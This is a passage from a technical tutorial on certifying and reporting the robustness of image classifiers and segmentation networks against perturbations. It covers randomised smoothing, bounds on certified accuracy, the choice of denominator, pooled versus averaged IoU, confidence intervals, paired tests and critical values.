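Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees aren't deterministic. They argue that the method provides meaningful assurance where deterministic tools can't run at all, and those tools did run out of memory on their networks. Liu, Chi and colleagues also begin by estimating output ranges under a distribution of perturbations. They work on YOLO object detectors, where the danger is that a small change makes the detector miss an object.

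The defence of sampling is strongest when the question is about random variation, such as independent sensor faults. If the question is about an attacker, the lack of a proof doesn't make a random sample any better at finding the worst image.

Randomised smoothing offers another kind of probabilistic guarantee. It runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and combines the answers, which produces a new, smoothed classifier. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) extended the method to segmentation. The guarantee covers the worst image within an L2 ball, so it holds against attacks within that ball. But as VeriVITAL points out, it applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. Reducing the noise to zero would recover the original network but shrink the ball to a single point.

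Hashemi and colleagues compare the two approaches on Cityscapes, a dataset of larger street scenes, and report that theirs is less conservative. They use the simple method without a surrogate and 921 calibration images, which takes 3.5 minutes on average. They assume uniform sampling and leave worst-case distributions to future work, so part of their advantage may come from solving an easier problem.

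A third option is to train a network that is easier to certify. A poster from ANITI (2026), an AI institute in Toulouse, proposes 1-Lipschitz networks for segmentation. The output of such a network can't change by more than the input does, so bounding the effect of an attack takes little computation. This doesn't help assess an existing network without that property.

| Method | Network covered | Altered images covered | Certainty |
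|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | the original | every image in the input set | certain |
| Conformal inference | the original | at least 99.9% of images drawn from a chosen distribution | 99.7% confidence |
| Randomised smoothing | a smoothed version | every image in an L2 ball | high confidence |
| 1-Lipschitz network | one trained for the purpose | every image in an L2 ball | certain |

The L2 balls in the last two rows would have to be very large to cover these darkening attacks. If 20,736 channels each fall from above 150 grey levels to 5 or less, the L2 distance between the original and altered images is more than 80 on the 0–1 scale. Even a ball centred in the middle of the darkened set needs a radius of about 1.4 to contain the whole set. By comparison, the noise in the ANITI poster's example has a norm of 0.25.

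## Summarising robustness across a test set

A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly in every version the attack allows. We rarely know this share exactly, because the verifier usually returns "unknown" for some images, but its verdicts on individual images give a lower and an upper bound.

### Certified accuracy and its upper bound

Suppose we test 100 images. The network classifies 90 correctly before the attack. Of those 90, the verifier certifies 70, falsifies 5 and leaves 15 unknown.

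Certified accuracy is the share of all images that are certified, which is 70% here. Robust accuracy is therefore at least 70%, and at most 85%, which it would reach if all 15 unknown images were robust. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) also places the true value in an interval, and narrows the interval by improving the verification of each input.

The ten misclassified images count as failures if the input set contains the original image. Near-blackout sets don't contain it, so for that rule we must either run the verifier on these ten images too or state that we count them as failures.

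### Choosing the denominator

Dividing by the 90 correctly classified images instead of all 100 raises the certified share to 77.8% and the upper limit to 94.4%. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* that both denominators are in use. Dividing by all images measures how often the network is both correct and robust, while dividing by the correctly classified ones measures how often a correct answer survives the attack.

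The difference is largest for inaccurate networks. In the comparison of ImageStar with ERAN on CIFAR-10 photographs, the network classified only 48 of 100 images correctly.

| δ | Tool | Certified | Share of the 48 correct images | Share of all 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | both | 48 | 100% | 48% |
| 0.008 and 0.01 | ERAN | 46 | 95.8% | 46% |
| 0.008 and 0.01 | ImageStar | 47 | 97.9% | 47% |
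| 0.012 and 0.015 | ERAN | 44 | 91.7% | 44% |
| 0.012 and 0.015 | ImageStar | 46 | 95.8% | 46% |

Tran and colleagues report these results as fractions of the 48 images that the network classifies correctly, which suits a comparison of verifiers. Calling the network "100% robust" would be misleading, since it gets more than half of the 100 images wrong without any attack. The brightening set contains the original image, so robust accuracy on these 100 images cannot exceed 48%. At δ = 0.015, it is therefore between 46% and 48%.

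Measuring robustness only on correctly classified images can also reverse the ranking of two networks. Suppose network A classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and the verifier certifies 72 of them, while network B classifies 60 correctly and the verifier certifies 54. B has a higher share of its correct images certified (90% against 80%), but A has higher certified accuracy over all 100 images (72% against 54%). B's mistakes raise its share, because the images it misclassifies are left out of the denominator and are probably harder than average.

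The percentages in the ImageStar digit experiment are also out of the correctly classified images only. The small network is 98% accurate, so if the selected images are typical of those it classifies correctly, a certified share of 87% gives a certified accuracy of roughly 0.98 × 87% = 85%.

### Timeouts, memory failures and automatic passes

An image on which the verifier runs out of time or memory stays in the denominator. Like any other unknown image, it counts as a failure for the lower limit and as a success for the upper one. If we dropped the 15 unknown images from the example, we would report 70 of 75, or 93.3%, which would be accurate for the full set only if the unknown images were robust at the same rate as the decided ones.

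Bosman and colleagues attribute most of their undecided cases to perturbations close to the boundary between safe and unsafe sizes, where verification is hardest. Leaving out undecided images would therefore probably remove many borderline cases.

Counting timeouts only as failures can also distort comparisons between networks. Bosman and colleagues retrained one small digit network on attacked images, which made it more robust but also much harder to verify. Depending on the training method, 59 or 69 times as many queries timed out as for the ordinary version. A table with only the certified share could hide much of the improvement, so we also need to report the upper limit on the robust share.

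Sometimes a published table gives only an error for a whole setting. For the large digit network at δ = 0.015, the polytope method ran out of memory at all three thresholds, and Tran and colleagues don't report how many images it had certified by then. Based on that method alone, the share of robust images could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. ImageStar certified at least 99 of the images at each of these settings, so the memory failures are not evidence that the network lacks robustness.

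Images with no movable pixel pass automatically and need to be counted separately. If 20 of the 70 certified images in the example have no movable pixel, certified accuracy is still 70%, which is the right figure for a typical mix of images. But the attack can change only 70 of the 90 correctly classified images, and the verifier certified 50 of those 70, or 71.4%.

### Averaging or pooling segmentation scores

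A segmentation network gets a score for each image. We can average these scores, or add up the pixel counts over all images and calculate one pooled score.

The two methods give the same RV if all images are the same size, because every image then has the same denominator. They can give very different values for RS. Suppose the attack covers 1 input pixel in one image and affects no output pixels, while in another it covers 25 input pixels and affects 50 output pixels. The RS values are 0 and 2, so their average is 1.0. The pooled score is 50/26, or about 1.92, because pooling weights each image by its number of attacked pixels instead of equally, and the second image has 25 of the 26.

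Images without attacked pixels have no RS, so the average has to leave them out. They don't affect the pooled score as long as the verifier certifies all their output pixels.

With IoU, pooling can hide the loss of small objects. Suppose a large bird covers 9,900 pixels in one image and a small bird covers 100 pixels in another. Under attack, the model still segments the large bird perfectly but misses the small one entirely. The IoU values for the class "bird" are 1 and 0, which average 0.5, but the pooled IoU is 9,900/10,000 = 0.99.

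*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* showed in 2024 that this happens with real networks. The study attacked each photograph with ten search methods in an L∞ ball of radius 8/255 and calculated mean IoU both ways. The two networks below were both trained on attacked images, but with different methods and architectures.

| Network | Pooled mean IoU under attack | Average of per-image mean IoU under attack |
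|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, trained with the SegPGD attack | 5.9% | 13.3% |
| UPerNet (tiny version), trained with ordinary gradient attacks | 32.8% | 13.2% |

Under attack, the second network's pooled score is more than five times the first's, but their per-image scores are almost equal. Without an attack, the second network scores 72% pooled and 74% per image, so the choice of method makes little difference for that network. The two scores probably diverge under attack because the second network preserves large objects but loses small ones. The predicted label maps support this, since small birds disappear completely while a large one mostly survives.

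The pooled score is nevertheless the usual one, according to *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*. The paper also notes that a search working on one image at a time cannot minimise a pooled IoU directly, because the score depends on the output for every test image. Its attack instead minimises an upper bound, based on the fact that the IoU of a class is never higher than the share of its pixels that the network labels correctly. Each correctly labelled pixel is given a weight of 1/N, where N is the total number of pixels in its class, and the attack tries to make the total weight in each image as low as possible. A pooled IoU found this way may be higher than the true worst case.

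For certified results, we can pool the lower limit on a class's IoU by adding up its counts over all images: the class's pixels T, the uncertified ones a and the possible gains b. The pooled IoU is at least

(sum of T − sum of a) / (sum of T + sum of b)

The per-image average should leave out classes that appear in neither map of an image.

### Sampling error

The bounds of 70% and 85% describe the 100 images we tested. To estimate how the network would do on other images from the same source, we must also allow for chance in the choice of images.

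For a share p of n images, the Wilson interval is a good general method:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

At 95% confidence, z is 1.96. If a verifier certifies 87 of 100 randomly chosen images, as ImageStar did for the small digit network at its mildest setting, the interval runs from about 79% to 92%. With 870 of 1,000, the interval would be about 85% to 89%.

The simpler formula p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n) gives an interval of zero width when p is 100%, which wrongly implies that no other image could fail. This matters for robustness tests because perfect scores are common. For a score of 48 out of 48, the Wilson interval is 92.6% to 100%.

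To account for both sampling error and unknown verdicts, we can take the lower end of the interval for the certified share and the upper end of the interval for the share that is either certified or unknown. In the example of 100 images, the 70 certified images give an interval from 60% to 78%, and the 85 that are certified or unknown give one from 77% to 91%. Robust accuracy on the wider population is therefore likely to lie between 60% and 91%. Testing more images would reduce the sampling error, but closing the gap between 70% and 85% requires resolving the unknown verdicts.

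The formula assumes that the images were chosen at random. An experimenter who takes the first 100 images of a test set has to argue that the set's order is arbitrary, and one who picks images that look suitable can't use the formula.

For segmentation, we calculate the confidence interval using images rather than pixels as the unit. One hundred digit images contain 78,400 output pixels, but neighbouring pixels tend to fail together, so treating them as independent would make the interval far too narrow. A common method is the bootstrap, in which we draw 100 images at random from our 100, with repeats allowed, recalculate the score, and repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. This works for both average and pooled scores.

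None of these intervals accounts for differences between training runs. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports extreme variance in certified robustness among networks that differ only in their training seed. An interval for one trained network therefore can't support a claim about its architecture or training method. Such a claim requires several networks trained with different seeds.

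### Comparing two networks on the same images

Suppose the verifier certifies 87 of 100 images for network A and 80 for network B. Their separate confidence intervals are 79% to 92% and 71% to 87%. These overlap, but that doesn't mean the difference is due to chance. If both networks were tested on the same images, we can compare them using the images where their results differ.

| | Certified for both | Only for A | Only for B | For neither |
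|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 79 | 8 | 1 | 12 |
| Second case | 70 | 17 | 10 | 3 |

The totals are 87 and 80 in both cases. If neither network had an advantage, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour A or B. In the first case, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 would then have about a 4% chance of occurring, which is reasonable evidence that A does better. In the second case, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 10 would have about a 25% chance, which is weak evidence. This is the exact form of McNemar's test.

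Pairing works best when the same images are difficult for both networks. Bosman and colleagues measured this for 12 networks that classify digits by comparing how large a perturbation each network could withstand on each image. On test images, the rank correlation between pairs of networks averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.13 to 0.72, so the benefit depends heavily on which networks we compare.

Published totals sometimes allow a paired test even without the verdicts on individual images. At a threshold of 250 and δ = 0.005, ImageStar certified 99 images for the medium digit network and 87 for the small one. If both tests used the same 100 images, only one image lacked a certificate on the medium network, so the small network can have been ahead on at most that one. The images on which the networks differed then split either 12 to 0 or 13 to 1 in favour of the medium network, and coin tosses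 would produce a split that uneven less than 0.2% of the time. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, ImageStar certified two more images than ERAN at the largest δ. Even if it certified every image that ERAN did, coin tosses would produce a 2 to 0 split, in one direction or the other, 50% of the time.

Some disagreements may come from the verifier rather than the networks. Two networks are proven to differ only on images certified for one and falsified for the other. A full comparison therefore needs a table of all nine combinations of verdicts, plus a rule for misclassified images.

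### Curves and critical values

Changing the test setting can reverse the ranking of two networks. Bosman and colleagues give an example with L∞ balls. At a radius of 0.012, a common choice in earlier work, one of their digit networks is robust on 100% of its correctly classified training images and another on 93% of its own. At a radius of 0.04, the first is robust on 49% and the second on 66%.

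A curve of certified accuracy against the threshold or width shows such crossings, and we can draw it without knowing in advance what size of change matters. To show the unknown verdicts, we can draw a second curve for the upper limit and shade the area between the two.

Bosman and colleagues find a critical value for each image, which is the largest radius at which the network provably keeps the correct label. These values form a robustness distribution over the test set. The share of images that are robust at a given radius is the share whose critical value is at least that large. We can also summarise the distribution by its median, or by the value that 90% of images meet or exceed.

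They find each value with a form of binary search over 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399. If the verifier certifies the image at 0.101, for example, every smaller radius is safe too, and the search moves to larger ones. They run two queries at once and stop one early if the other's result makes it unnecessary. The search took about 12 queries and 3.5 hours of processor time per image, averaged over the 12 digit networks. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tries to reduce the computation needed to test many images at one radius by verifying similar inputs together.

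When the verifier fails near the critical value, the search gives only a range between the largest certified radius and the smallest known failure. If the verifier certifies an image at 0.003, runs out of time at 0.005 and 0.007, and finds a failure at 0.009, Bosman and colleagues record the safe value, 0.003. Such ranges occurred for only 61 of 2,301 combinations of image and ordinary digit network. For one convolutional traffic-sign network trained on attacked images, they occurred for every test image and had an average width of 0.048, or about 12 grey levels, so that network's distribution of safe values mostly reflects the verifier's limits.

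For 11 of the 12 digit networks, the values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. If this held generally, we could estimate the robustness of untested images from a modest sample. But the values for most of the networks trained on attacked images did not fit this distribution, and we have no reason to expect brightness thresholds to follow it.

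A distribution over all images can hide differences between classes. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found significant differences between the digits in most cases, so a network may be much easier to fool on some digits than on others.

### Which brightness rules have a critical value

A critical value makes sense only if the sets are nested as we vary one quantity. Otherwise an image might pass, fail and pass again, and no single value would separate safe settings from unsafe ones.

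| Rule | Quantity varied | Critical value? |
|---|---|---|
| Brightening | threshold | yes |
| Slight darkening, independent pixels | threshold, or largest permitted darkening | yes |
| Near-blackout darkening | δ | yes, if the network labels the blacked-out image correctly |
| Near-blackout darkening | threshold | no |
| One shared coefficient, from zero to a limit | the limit | yes |
| One shared coefficient, from zero to a limit | threshold | no |
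| Attacker chooses which pixels to change | maximum number of pixels | yes |
| New random selection of pixels at each cap | cap | no |

For brightening, the critical threshold is the point below which the network stops being robust. Take the image (0.98, 0.92, 0.60, 0.05), and suppose the network is robust when the first two pixels may brighten but not when the third may as well. Every threshold above 0.60 and up to 0.92 selects the same two pixels, so the network is robust at any threshold above 0.60 and fails at 0.60. It may be clearer to report that the network is robust to brightening the image's two brightest pixels but not its three brightest. An 8-bit greyscale image has at most 256 different intensities, so a binary search for the critical threshold needs about eight queries if the verifier returns a definite result for each.

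For near-blackout darkening, the same search over thresholds can give a wrong answer, because a certificate at threshold 245 doesn't cover threshold 250. So we have to test every threshold of interest and report the results separately. The critical δ at a fixed threshold doesn't have this problem, but it measures how far pixels may rise above black rather than how far they may fall from their original values.

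When the attacker chooses which pixels to change, as in the L0 attacks that *FocusBranch* covers, the critical value is a whole number of pixels. If the verifier certifies an image at five pixels and finds a failure at six, the critical value is five.

### What a report must state

Besides the rule, the choice of images and the counts of verdicts and automatic passes at each setting, a summary for a test set needs:

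- the dataset and split that the images came from
- how the summary treats images that the network misclassified before the attack
- the numbers of timeouts and memory failures among the unknown images
- the lower and upper limits on robust accuracy, with the denominator stated in words
- for segmentation, whether each score is an average over images or a pooled figure, and both versions of IoU and RS
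- a confidence interval, its method and confidence level, and the number of separately trained networks
- for a comparison, the table of paired verdicts on the same images
- for critical values, the largest certified and smallest falsified value for each image
- a file with one row per image and setting, so that readers can recalculate the summary with a different denominator
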